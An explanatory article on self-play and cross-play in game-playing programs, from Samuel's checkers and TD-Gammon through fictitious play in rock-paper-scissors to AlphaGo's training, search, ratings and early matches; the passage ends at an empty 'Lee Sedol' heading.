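# Self-play and cross-play: how game-playing neural networks learn from each other, from AlphaGo to 2026

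## What self-play and cross-play are, and how a game result becomes a training signal

In self-play, a game-playing program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, and a learning rule adjusts it based on the results. Cross-play is play between agents (programs that choose actions) from separate training runs, and researchers use it both to train agents and to test them. Arthur Samuel used self-play for a checkers program in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro used it for a backgammon program around 1990. Google DeepMind used it for part of the training of AlphaGo, which beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016. Self-play needs no human teacher, because the opponent improves whenever the learner does, and a computer can play far more games than a person could in a lifetime. However, a program that has only played itself may not play as well against other opponents.

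### Go, and the words for describing a player

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, with Black starting. Stones never move, but a player can capture a stone or a connected group by filling the last empty point next to it, and then removes it from the board. Players try to surround empty points, which are called territory. The game ends when both players pass. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is territory plus stones on the board, while under Japanese rules it is territory plus captures. The two methods rarely produce different winners. Moving first gives Black an advantage, so White receives compensation called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5 points, with the half point preventing a draw. A clearly weaker player takes Black and begins with handicap stones, typically two to nine, already on the board.

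A policy is a rule that gives each legal move a probability. A value is the result to expect from a position. Either can be represented by a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable weights. A policy network outputs move probabilities, and a value network outputs a predicted result. The reward is the number that training aims to increase. In Go it is usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which makes Go a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Reinforcement learning is training from rewards, without examples of correct moves. This is difficult in a game like Go because the reward comes only once, after about 200 moves, and doesn't show which move decided the game. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

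Most strong programs also search, meaning they simulate continuations before they move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classic design as a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores each position. Alan Turing proposed this combination in 1952, and Deep Blue still used it when it beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Such programs usually combine the scores with minimax, which works backwards from the end of the look-ahead and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. Go programs later moved to Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations and runs more simulations on the promising ones.

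To compare players, researchers fit Elo ratings to game results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts that the higher-rated player will score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, or 50% for equal ratings, 76% for a gap of 200 and 91% for a gap of 400. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The formula also relies on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

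### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program needed eight or ten hours of machine time to learn to play better than the person who wrote it. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and worked back from those scores by minimax. Each score was a weighted sum of board features. Samuel always included piece advantage and fixed in advance how it counted. The program chose 16 other features from a list of 38 and set their weights.

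Samuel had little success with a single program that learned while playing both sides, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta copied Alpha's weights, so Alpha faced a better opponent in the next game. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to get it out of a dead end.

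The game result therefore decided only who the next opponent would be, or when to shove. Alpha learned from move to move by comparing scores. The program saved the score it gave a position without looking ahead and compared it, one move later, with a score based on look-ahead. If the later score was higher, the features that had raised the position's original score gained weight and those that had lowered it lost weight; if it was lower, the reverse. A score based on looking several moves further ahead deserves more trust, so the program adjusted its immediate scores to match. Samuel pointed out in a footnote that scores can agree with later scores without measuring who is winning. A program that counted the squares on the board, for example, would agree with itself perfectly. Keeping the role of piece advantage fixed prevented this problem.

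In the first 28 games Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and by the end it was described as "a better-than-average player". But its learning was erratic, with at least 20 different features holding the largest weight at some point. One cause was that the learning rule treated a blunder by the opponent as proof that Alpha's earlier position had been good. Samuel made the corrections smaller in such cases, introduced new features more slowly, and let Beta change only after Alpha had won a majority of games. In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6.

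Samuel warned against strictly comparing the two series, despite the apparent large improvement, because Beta was upgraded less often in the later one, partly due to a programming error. An easy win over an opponent that doesn't change means less than a narrow win over one that keeps improving. Scores between Alpha and Beta also couldn't show how good either was at checkers, so Samuel needed human players to measure that. His follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much stronger program that still could not outplay checker masters.

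### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a dice race in which two players move checkers around a track in opposite directions, and either can send a lone enemy checker back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural network that took a position as input and predicted the result, including whether the win would count double. The program used the same network for both sides, playing the legal move with the best predicted result for the side to move. The network's weights were random at the start, so the early games were aimless and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people.

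The learning rule, temporal difference learning, moves each prediction toward the next one. Suppose the network gives White a 60% chance after one move and 70% after the next. The earlier figure was probably too low, so the rule shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised it. A setting called lambda controls how far back the correction reaches. At 0.5, the position one move earlier gets half of the correction and the one before that gets a quarter. The rule moves the last prediction toward the actual result, since no prediction follows it. Over many games, the result's influence spreads back from the final positions, where prediction is easy, to the opening. This directly addresses the credit assignment problem. It also gives the result a larger role than Samuel did, because every prediction is anchored to the outcome of the game instead of to piece advantage.

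After as many as 200,000 games, networks given only the raw positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had built using expert games. Tesauro gave the versions that later played champions some human knowledge by adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to their input. Version 1.0 lost a net 13 points over 51 games against leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, with more training and a short search, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The loss per game fell from about 0.25 points to 0.03, though the dice can strongly affect results over so few games. Perhaps better evidence is that experts changed how they played. For 30 years they had favoured one risky move for three common opening rolls, but after Robertie published the program's analysis, a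 safer move almost completely replaced it.

Tesauro cautioned that this success might not carry over to games without dice. Dice push the games into positions that neither side would have chosen, so the network sees a wide range of them. Without dice, a program that plays itself might visit only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy whose predictions come true because both sides follow it. He noted that researchers had already found such problems in checkers and Go. He suggested adding randomness by hand, either in the starting positions or in the choice of moves.

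### Why an equal opponent teaches most

Samuel's and Tesauro's learners both faced opponents of about their own strength, and some arithmetic shows why this helps. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the learner correctly predicts its chance of winning, p. A win then exceeds the prediction by 1 − p, and a loss falls short of it by p. The average squared difference between the result and the prediction is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p), the variance of the result.

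When the learner's win probability p is 0.5, the variance of the result is 0.25. At p = 0.99, an Elo gap of about 800 points, the variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. A learner that wins 99 games in 100 almost always gets the expected result, and even perfect play could add only one win per hundred games. The variance is the same for a learner that loses 99 games in 100. That learner has plenty of room to improve, but only about one game in a hundred gives it a win to learn from.

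Variance limits how much players can learn from a result, but high variance doesn't guarantee that they learn anything. Two people tossing a coin have p = 0.5, yet neither improves, because the result doesn't depend on their choices. Even when it does, an even match between bad players may teach them only to beat bad players. The expression is still useful for choosing opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists x(1 − x), where x is the win rate, among the weightings in use.

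### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Playing against an evenly matched opponent that keeps improving makes a learner stronger in games where strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ranking. Consider two learners that both start by playing rock, where a win scores 1 point, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0.

One learner always plays the best response to its latest version, meaning the strategy that scores highest against that version. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The other learner plays the best response to the average of all its past versions. Game theorists call this second method fictitious play, after a procedure that George Brown published in 1951. When two moves tie for best, the learner plays the one it did not play last.

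| Round | Answer to the latest version | Answer to the average of all versions | Tally of the averaging learner (rock–paper–scissors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | 1–0–0 |
| 2 | paper | paper | 1–1–0 |
| 3 | scissors | paper | 1–2–0 |
| 4 | rock | scissors | 1–2–1 |
| 5 | paper | scissors | 1–2–2 |
| 6 | scissors | scissors | 1–2–3 |
| 7 | rock | rock | 2–2–3 |
| 8 | paper | rock | 3–2–3 |
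| 9 | scissors | rock | 4–2–3 |
| 10 | rock | paper | 4–3–3 |

At the start of round 3 in the averaging learner's column, the record holds one rock and one paper. Paper would score 1 + 0 = 1 against them, scissors −1 + 1 = 0 and rock 0 − 1 = −1, so the learner plays paper again. The record then holds one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors tie at 1, so the learner follows the tie rule and plays scissors in round 4.

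The learner that responds only to its latest version cycles forever. Each version beats the one before it in every game, and version 4 is the same as version 1. The averaging learner also keeps changing its move, but from round 2 on, each block of nine rounds contains three of each move, so each move's share of its record approaches one third.

In the game's Nash equilibrium, both players choose each move one third of the time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and here every move scores 0 on average against an opponent who mixes the moves equally. Exploitability measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium, as the average amount a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game, which here is 0. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. The record after ten rounds, 4–3–3,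 has an exploitability of 0.1, since paper would win 0.4 of the time and lose 0.3, and an equal mix has an exploitability of 0. Low exploitability limits a player's losses but doesn't ensure the largest winnings against a weak opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the equal mix only breaks even, while paper would win every round.

In the table, the circling learner's ten moves also add up to 4–3–3, so its average looks just as good, but only because every win is worth the same. If a win with rock is worth 2 points and the other scores stay the same, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. The circling learner still plays rock, paper and scissors in turn, a third of the time each, and an opponent who always plays rock now wins an average of a third of a point per round against that mix. Fictitious play, started from rock with the same tie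 rule, plays rock, paper, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, paper, paper, and from round 2 on, each block of eight rounds contains exactly two rocks, four papers and two scissors. It finds the right proportions because it keeps a running score, which the circling learner discards.

Even small details such as the tie rule affect how quickly the average approaches equilibrium. If the learner repeats its last move in a tie, its runs in the plain game keep getting longer (one rock, three papers, six scissors, nine rocks, and so on). After ten rounds the tally is 1–3–6, with an exploitability of 0.3, which falls to 0.13 after 46 rounds. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) that in rock-paper-scissors with any positive prizes, and in larger games with the same circular structure, the average approaches equilibrium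 at a rate of at worst about 1/√T after T rounds, whatever the tie rule. At that rate, cutting the exploitability tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Julia Robinson's 1951 proof covers every two-player zero-sum game, but under her bound the same tenfold cut in a game with three moves could take ten thousand times as many rounds.

Neural networks cannot carry out fictitious play exactly, because finding a best response to an average of networks takes a long training run. Zhang and colleagues describe a common approximation, which is to keep the earlier versions and draw one at random as the opponent for each game. AlphaGo's training against earlier versions of itself belongs to this family. As in the table, the average over versions approaches equilibrium, but the newest version need not. The newest version in the table plays the same move every time, so anyone who knows that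 move can beat it.

### Opponent, partner, test

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy gets at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. If self-play reached an equilibrium, the resulting program would have this guarantee even against players it never met in training. Nobody can compute the equilibrium in Go or check how far a program is from it, so the guarantee there is a theoretical ideal. It also doesn't hold in games with three or more players.

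When the other agent is a training partner and both receive the same reward, the guarantee does not hold even in principle. For example, suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. Both conventions are equilibria, and an agent trained by self-play will learn one of them and score 1 every time with its own copies. But if half of many separate training runs settle on left and half on right, agents from two different runs will collide half the time. Each agent has learned a sound convention that the other has never encountered, and no amount of further practice with its own copies would reveal the problem.

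The third use of another agent is as a test, with learning switched off. What the result shows depends on the opponent. A win rate against the previous version is easy to measure but can mislead. In the rock-paper-scissors cycle, the learner always beats its previous version but makes no overall progress. For this reason, Samuel and Tesauro tested their programs against human players. Cross-play with separately trained agents also provides an outside test, and it allows thousands of games. A harsher test is to train an adversary solely to beat one fixed player. The adversary's winnings are a lower bound on that player's exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. An adversary's failure is weaker evidence, since a better one might succeed.

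## AlphaGo's training against earlier versions of itself

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained AlphaGo's policy network to imitate strong human players, as described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. They then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used games generated by the improved copy to train a value network to predict results. During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks using Monte Carlo tree search.

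Looking ahead in Go is difficult because a position offers about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and games last nearly twice as long. A policy network narrows the search by picking out the moves worth trying, and a value network makes it shallower by scoring positions without playing on to the end. Chess programs scored positions with hand-written formulas. These failed in Go because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, concepts such as influence and the safety of a group depend on the whole board.

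| Network | What it learned from | Separate lessons | Training time on 50 graphics processors (GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy network | moves by strong human players | 28.4 million moves | about three weeks |
| Self-play policy network | results of games against its earlier versions | 1.28 million results | one day |
| Value network | results of games the self-play network played against itself | over 30 million results | one week |

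### Imitating human players

The human data came from KGS, an online Go server, and included 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (amateur dan ranks run from 1 to 9, the strongest). Silver and colleagues kept a million positions for testing and trained the network on the rest. They encoded each position as a stack of 48 grids, recording facts such as the colour of each stone, the number of empty points next to its group and how recently it was played. The network's 13 layers turned these grids into a probability for every legal move.

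Each training step made the network a little more likely to choose the move the human had played. Let p(a|s) be the probability the network gave the human's move a in position s. The step changed the network's weights, σ, in the direction ∂log p(a|s)/∂σ, which is the direction in which log p(a|s) rises fastest.

On the test positions, the most accurate version ranked the human's move first 57.0% of the time. The best earlier result from another research group was 44.4%. AlphaGo did not use this version in matches. It was larger than the match version and averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, so it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5. It won 69% of games against the match version when both played without search, but only 5% when each guided a search with the same time limit, because its search could examine far fewer positions.

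Taking 5 milliseconds to choose a move was too slow for rollouts, the quick games that Go programs had long played from a position to the end to estimate its value. A rollout may need hundreds of moves, so Silver and colleagues trained a separate rollout policy that looked only at small patterns of stones. It matched the human's move 24.2% of the time but took only 2 microseconds to choose a move.

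### The pool of past opponents

An imitation network learns which moves a strong player would probably make, including mistakes, and its training does not reward winning. To train for winning instead, Silver and colleagues copied its weights into a second network of the same design, the self-play network, and trained the copy on game results.

The opponent pool at first held only the imitation network. In each round of training, the current self-play network played 128 games against one version drawn at random from the pool, and the learning rule then adjusted only the current network's weights. Every 500 rounds, the program added a copy of the current network to the pool. Training lasted 10,000 rounds, so by the last 500 the pool held 20 versions, including the original imitation network.

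Silver and colleagues drew the network's opponents at random from its earlier versions to keep it from overfitting to its current policy, that is, learning tricks that work mostly against its latest version. In *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, Igami (2017) describes play against many past versions as a practical substitute for solving Go exactly, which no computer can do.

AlphaGo's training only loosely approximates fictitious play. The network took just 500 small steps before the next version joined the pool, rather than finding a full best response. Silver and colleagues also kept the last version instead of an average, so the theory doesn't guarantee that it was close to equilibrium. They reported no training run without the pool, so the pool's effect on playing strength is unknown.

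The oldest opponents remained useful because results against them still varied. By the end, the self-play network beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. For a win probability p of exactly 80%, the variance of the result, p(1 − p), is 0.16, about two thirds of its maximum of 0.25. The pool was narrow in another way, though, because every member descended from the same imitation network. Igami compares the self-play network to top human players given longer careers and more experience. That seems a fair description of where the network started, but unlike human professionals, it never played opponents who had learned the game elsewhere.

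### From a result to a change in the weights

After each batch of games, the program went back through the moves and changed the weights, now written ρ, in proportion to

(∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ) × (z − v(s)).

The first factor is the one from imitation learning, except that a is now a move from the training game instead of a human's move. In the second factor, z is the result of the game for the player who made the move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The term v(s) is a prediction of that result from the position before the move. *CS486/686 Lecture Slides* (Poupart, 2017) explains this kind of update as the imitation update rescaled by the reward that followed. The update makes the network more likely to repeat the move if the second factor is positive and less likely if it is negative.

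On a scale from −1 to +1, v = 0.7 means a predicted 85% chance of winning, because 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The factor is then 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 after a win and −1 − 0.7 = −1.7 after a loss, so a surprising loss changes the weights nearly six times as much as an expected win, in the opposite direction. If the prediction is right, the two balance out on average, since 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.15 × 1.7.

The network still learns, because different moves from the same position lead to different results. Suppose it plays either move A or move B there, equally often. It wins 90% of games after A and 80% after B, which averages to the 85% above. The average factor for A is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.7 = +0.1, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 1.7 = −0.1. Over many games A becomes more likely and B less likely, even though both usually win.

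The prediction v is called a baseline, and leaving it out would not change the average direction of learning. With v = 0, the average factors would be +0.8 for A and +0.6 for B. Both moves would be pushed up, but their probabilities must add up to 1, so only the difference between the factors counts, and that is 0.2 with or without the baseline. The baseline reduces noise, in this example by cutting the average squared factor from 1 to 0.51. Silver and colleagues had no value network for the first run, so they set the baseline to zero. They then repeated the whole training sequence with the value network from the first run as the baseline, which they said made the program slightly stronger.

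### Which move deserves the credit?

The 10,000 batches of 128 games make 1.28 million games, each with a single result. At about 200 moves per game, those results served as feedback on roughly 256 million moves, whereas the imitation network had a separate correct answer for every position it trained on.

A baseline does not single out the move that lost the game. Suppose the predicted result is 0.7 until a player blunders, which lowers it to −0.2, and the player then loses. The blunder is weighted by −1 − 0.7 = −1.7, but so is every sound move made while the prediction was 0.7. The moves after the blunder are weighted by −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, however good they were. This happens because the update compares every prediction with the final result. Tesauro's method compares each prediction with the next, so it would show a sudden drop at the blunder.

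Repetition separates good moves from bad ones, because sound moves turn up more often than blunders in games that the player wins. The separation takes many games, even in the simple example with moves A and B. The average factor is 0.1 in size, but the factor in a single game has a standard deviation of 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. It therefore takes about 140 games with A, or about 260 with B, before the average is twice as large as its standard error. Hardly any Go position after the opening occurs that often. The network can still learn because it uses the same weights in every position, so a correction from one game also changes its play in similar positions.

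The same difficulty affects language models that learn from whether a final answer was right. In *Eric Jang*, the notes to a podcast episode about rebuilding AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel points out that plain policy-gradient training, the kind described here, must identify which of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) produced the right answer. AlphaGo's successors avoided much of this problem by using the results of search as training targets for each move.

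### How much stronger the network became

The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network, which corresponds to a lead of at least 240 Elo points. The imitation network was in the training pool, so a test against an outside opponent matters more. Silver and colleagues played the self-play network against Pachi, an open-source Go program that ranked 2 dan on KGS and ran 100,000 simulations before each move. The self-play network won 85% of the games without using search, drawing each move from its output probabilities.

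The AlphaGo paper compares the self-play network's 85% win rate against Pachi with 11% for an earlier network from other work that had only imitated humans. The difference overstates what self-play added, since AlphaGo's own imitation network was already much stronger than that earlier one. In a separate tournament, the imitation network won 55% of its games against Pachi without any search, with Pachi running 400,000 simulations per move. Pachi's settings differed between the two tests, so subtracting 55% from 85% doesn't measure the gain either. The head-to-head score between AlphaGo's two networks is a cleaner measure, and the Pachi games confirm that the gain carried over to at least one program from outside the training pool.

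Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, also reached this level without search and without human games, though training took much longer than with them. Their program, QZero, started from random play and trained for five months on seven GPUs. Its single network predicted the result of each possible move and learned by shifting its predictions toward later ones, much as TD-Gammon did. The newest version played itself rather than a pool of past opponents, but it trained on a store of up to 300 million positions, so games by earlier versions still influenced it. In three attempts to start training with only predictions as targets, the network's outputs collapsed to identical values. Three further attempts that used actual game results as targets at first all succeeded.

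Without search, QZero settled at 5 dan on an online Go platform, which Liu and Wang estimate as 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, which they rate at about 2,200 without search. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 1,517 that Silver and colleagues gave the imitation network without search. Silver and colleagues published no such rating for the self-play network, but adding 240 points for its 80% score against the imitation network would give only about 1,760. QZero may therefore be stronger than AlphaGo when neither uses search, although ratings from different groups of players aren't strictly comparable.

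### Thirty million games for the value network

The value network estimated the expected result of a game if the self-play network played both sides from a given position s. Its design was similar to that of the policy networks, but it output a single number, v(s). Training moved that number toward the actual result z, in steps proportional to the error z − v(s).

Silver and colleagues first trained the network on human games from KGS, and it overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone, but all of the roughly 180 positions from a game have the same winner. The network therefore memorised how particular games had ended instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

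Their remedy was to generate over 30 million new games and take only one position from each. They produced every game in three phases:

1. The program picked a random number U between 1 and 450, and the imitation network played the first U − 1 moves.
2. The program played one legal move completely at random.
3. The self-play network played both sides until the end.

The data set paired the position right after the random move with the game's final result. The first two phases made the positions more varied, much as Tesauro had suggested for games without dice. The third phase had to be pure self-play, because any move by another policy after the recorded position would have changed what the result measured.

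On this data the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 on new positions. The gap between training and test error shrank from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network had almost stopped memorising. The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is weaker evidence and not an exact measure of the improvement, because the test positions came from different kinds of games.

The value network also worked on human expert games, which it had not been trained to imitate. Silver and colleagues took positions from these games and compared the network's predictions with the average of 100 rollouts. The network predicted the results more accurately than rollouts with the fast policy. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the self-play network for every move, while using 15,000 times less computation. The practical reason for training a value network is that it condenses the results of many slow games into one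 quick calculation.

### How search used the networks

AlphaGo's search builds a tree of positions connected by moves. For each move it stores a visit count N, an average value Q from the simulations that went through the move, and a prior probability P from the imitation network. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves here) / (1 + N).

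The constant c was 5 in AlphaGo's match against the professional Fan Hui. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network considers likely but the search has not tried much. As the search visits a move more often, the move's bonus shrinks and the choice depends more on Q. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the same rule for AlphaGo Zero.

For example, suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.2. Its bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.31, for a total of 0.51. Move B has a prior of 0.1, 10 visits and an average value of 0.1. Its bonus is 5 × 0.1 × 10/11 = 0.45, for a total of 0.55. The next simulation tries B, even though A has a higher average and prior. If that simulation returns a value of −0.5, B's average drops to about 0.05 and its total to 0.46, and the search goes back to A.

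When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position with both the value network, which gives a prediction v, and a rollout using the fast policy, which gives a result z. It combines them as (1 − λ)v + λz, with λ = 0.5. If v is 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss (z = −1), the combined value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.3. AlphaGo includes this value in the average for each move that led to the position. Once a move at the edge has more than 40 visits, AlphaGo adds the resulting position to the tree and uses the imitation network to assign prior probabilities to the moves from it. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a few extreme evaluations can distort an average more easily than a count.

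AlphaGo was much stronger when it combined the two evaluations. With 5 seconds per move on one machine, its Elo rating was 2,890 with the mixture, 2,416 with rollouts alone and 2,177 with the value network alone. Silver and colleagues suggest that the two complement each other because the value network estimates the outcome of games between strong players, while a rollout follows weaker play but scores the final position exactly.

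*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team tuned the program's search settings automatically by playing each candidate setting against a fixed version of the program. Two rounds of tuning raised the win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% and 64.4%. When the team let the relative weights of the value network and rollouts vary with the move number, tuning gave the value network more weight in the opening and rollouts more weight near the end, where a rollout has fewer moves left to get wrong. Over successive versions, the value network's share grew until the team dropped rollouts.

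### Why the weaker network guided the search

AlphaGo's search took its priors from the imitation network, even though the self-play network beat that network in more than 80% of games. Silver and colleagues tried both and found that AlphaGo played better with the imitation network. They presumed this was because humans choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning aims for the single best move.

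The selection rule makes the explanation plausible. Suppose the favourite move has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.2, and a better move hasn't been tried yet, so its value counts as 0. If every earlier simulation went to the favourite, the search first tries the better move after about 20 simulations when its prior is 0.05, but after about 3,100 when its prior is 0.001. Ignoring the second choice does no harm when a network plays without search and its first choice is good, but search needs alternatives because it is meant to detect when the first choice is wrong.

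For the value network the preference was reversed, and predictions based on the self-play network's games worked better than those based on the imitation network's. Here the players' strength matters more than their variety. If weak players continue from a position that is winning only with accurate play, they often waste the advantage, and the recorded results make the position look even. Stronger players convert it more often, so their results come closer to the value under perfect play, which is what the search ideally needs. But the results still come from the self-play network facing itself, so the self-confirming mistakes that Tesauro warned about remain possible.

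The self-play network therefore influenced AlphaGo's matches only indirectly, through the value network trained on its games. It supplied neither the priors nor the rollout moves used in the search. Removing the value network lowered AlphaGo's Elo rating by 474 points, from 2,890 to 2,416. Self-play probably accounts for only part of this difference, since a value network trained on the imitation network's games would also have helped, though Silver and colleagues did not report by how much.

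For later versions, the team replaced these training games with stronger ones. According to Chen and colleagues, the team generated data for both the policy and value networks by having AlphaGo play itself with a very short search, for example a quarter of a second per move. The quality of the data depended on how strong these fast players were, so the team tuned them separately, which made them 129 to 300 Elo points stronger in each of four key versions.

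## AlphaGo's matches against Go programs and professionals

AlphaGo had learned from human game records and from playing earlier versions of itself. In 2015, a tournament tested it against other Go programs, and Silver and colleagues report no training on those games. AlphaGo then played professionals, from Fan Hui in October 2015 to Ke Jie in May 2017.

### The 2015 program tournament

AlphaGo played against the strongest commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen; the strongest open-source programs, Pachi and Fuego; and GnuGo, which used older search methods. All except GnuGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search. Each program ran on one machine and had at most 5 seconds per move. AlphaGo's machine had 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

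AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games (99.8%). A score this lopsided is a poor measure of the gap in strength, because one game can change the estimate substantially. If all the games had been against a single opponent, one loss would imply a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, while two losses would imply a lead of about 960.

To get closer contests, Silver and colleagues gave some opponents four handicap stones. AlphaGo still won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. White normally gives up komi in a handicap game, but Silver and colleagues kept it at 7.5 points because they had trained the value network for that komi. This made the four stones equal to three free moves, rather than the three and a half they equal under the usual rules.

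A version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs in total, won 77% of its games against the single-machine version. It also won every game against the other programs, none of which received a handicap. In tests at 2 seconds per move, going from one GPU to eight raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,181 to 2,890, while going from eight to 280, with more processors as well, raised it only to 3,168. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo rated higher than Crazy Stone, which had a rating of 1,929, so hardware alone doesn't explain AlphaGo's lead.

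### Checking the ratings against the results

Silver and colleagues fitted one Elo rating per player to the tournament results, treating a program with four handicap stones as a separate player. AlphaGo was rated 2,890 and Crazy Stone with four stones was rated 2,526, a gap of 364 points. The Elo formula predicts that AlphaGo would win 1/(1 + 10^(−364/400)) of these games, or 89%, but it won 77%. Against Zen with four stones, rated 2,413, the formula predicts 94%, but AlphaGo won 86%.

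The AlphaGo paper writes this formula with an exponential function, which has base e (about 2.718) instead of 10. That appears to be a mistake, because the paper also equates a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning, which is the result for base 10. Base e gives 64%. It would also predict that AlphaGo wins only 71% of games against Crazy Stone and 77% against Zen, so AlphaGo would seem to have done better than its rating predicted instead of worse.

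| Player | Opponent | Rating gap | Predicted score | Actual score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Crazy Stone, four stones | +364 | 89% | 77% (69–84) |
| AlphaGo | Zen, four stones | +477 | 94% | 86% (77–92) |
| AlphaGo | Pachi, four stones | +1,134 | 99.9% | 99% (97–100) |
| AlphaGo without the value network | Crazy Stone, four stones | −110 | 35% | 53% (44–61) |
| AlphaGo without the value network | Zen, four stones | +3 | 50% | 67% (56–76) |
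| Distributed AlphaGo | AlphaGo | +250 | 81% | 77% (70–82) |

When Crazy Stone and Zen received handicap stones, the full program did worse against them than predicted, while the version without the value network did better. All four predictions lie outside the 95% intervals. The value network therefore seems to have helped less against these opponents than the ratings suggest. The full program won 95% of its games against the version without the value network, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 rating points. The two versions' scores against Crazy Stone with four stones correspond to a lead of only about 190 points, and their scores against Zen give almost the same figure.

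One possible reason is that the value network had little experience of handicap games. Its training games began with the imitation network playing from the start of an ordinary game, whereas 35.4% of the human games used to train the imitation network were handicap games. But similar discrepancies appear in games without handicap stones. In such games against Crazy Stone, AlphaGo won 98% using rollouts alone and 74% using the value network alone, which would put the two versions about 490 points apart. When the two versions played each other, the rollout version won only 61% of games, a lead of about 80 points.

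A single rating can't represent a player that does well against one kind of opponent and badly against another. In an extreme case, three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. Each wins half of its games against the other two, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts 50% for every pairing even though the same side wins every time. The ratings from AlphaGo's tournament put the programs in a sensible order, but the gaps between them are inaccurate, and someone would need accurate gaps to predict results against a new opponent.

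The widths of the intervals suggest only about 120 games against the handicapped Crazy Stone and 80 against Zen, and the ratings are also uncertain. Among dozens of pairings, a few would miss the prediction by chance. But Silver and colleagues fitted the ratings to these same games, which should have made the predictions look better than they would on new ones. The misses are good evidence that the formula fits these pairings badly, though they don't show why.

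### Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional, had won the European championship three years in a row when he played the distributed version of AlphaGo in October 2015. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0, taking the first game by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap.

The players also held five informal games, of which AlphaGo won three. In the formal games, each side had an hour of thinking time followed by three 30-second overtime periods. The informal games had only the overtime periods. Before the match, Fan chose these conditions, and both sides agreed that only the formal games would decide the result. AlphaGo's two informal losses are only slight evidence that it was weaker at fast play. If the losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in informal games 22%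 of the time.

These ten games also connected the program tournament to human ratings. Silver and colleagues fixed their Elo scale by giving Fan his published rating of 2,908, and added all ten results to the tournament despite the different time limits. The distributed version of AlphaGo was rated 3,140. Its 232-point lead over Fan predicts a score of 79%, close to the 80% AlphaGo achieved. With so few games, an 80% score is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to a rating lead of between roughly zero and nearly 500 points. The programs' ratings relative to each other are based on far more games than their position on the human scale.

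Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles, studied the games and judged that AlphaGo had reached top amateur level but not professional level. He expected to beat it easily.

### Lee Sedol

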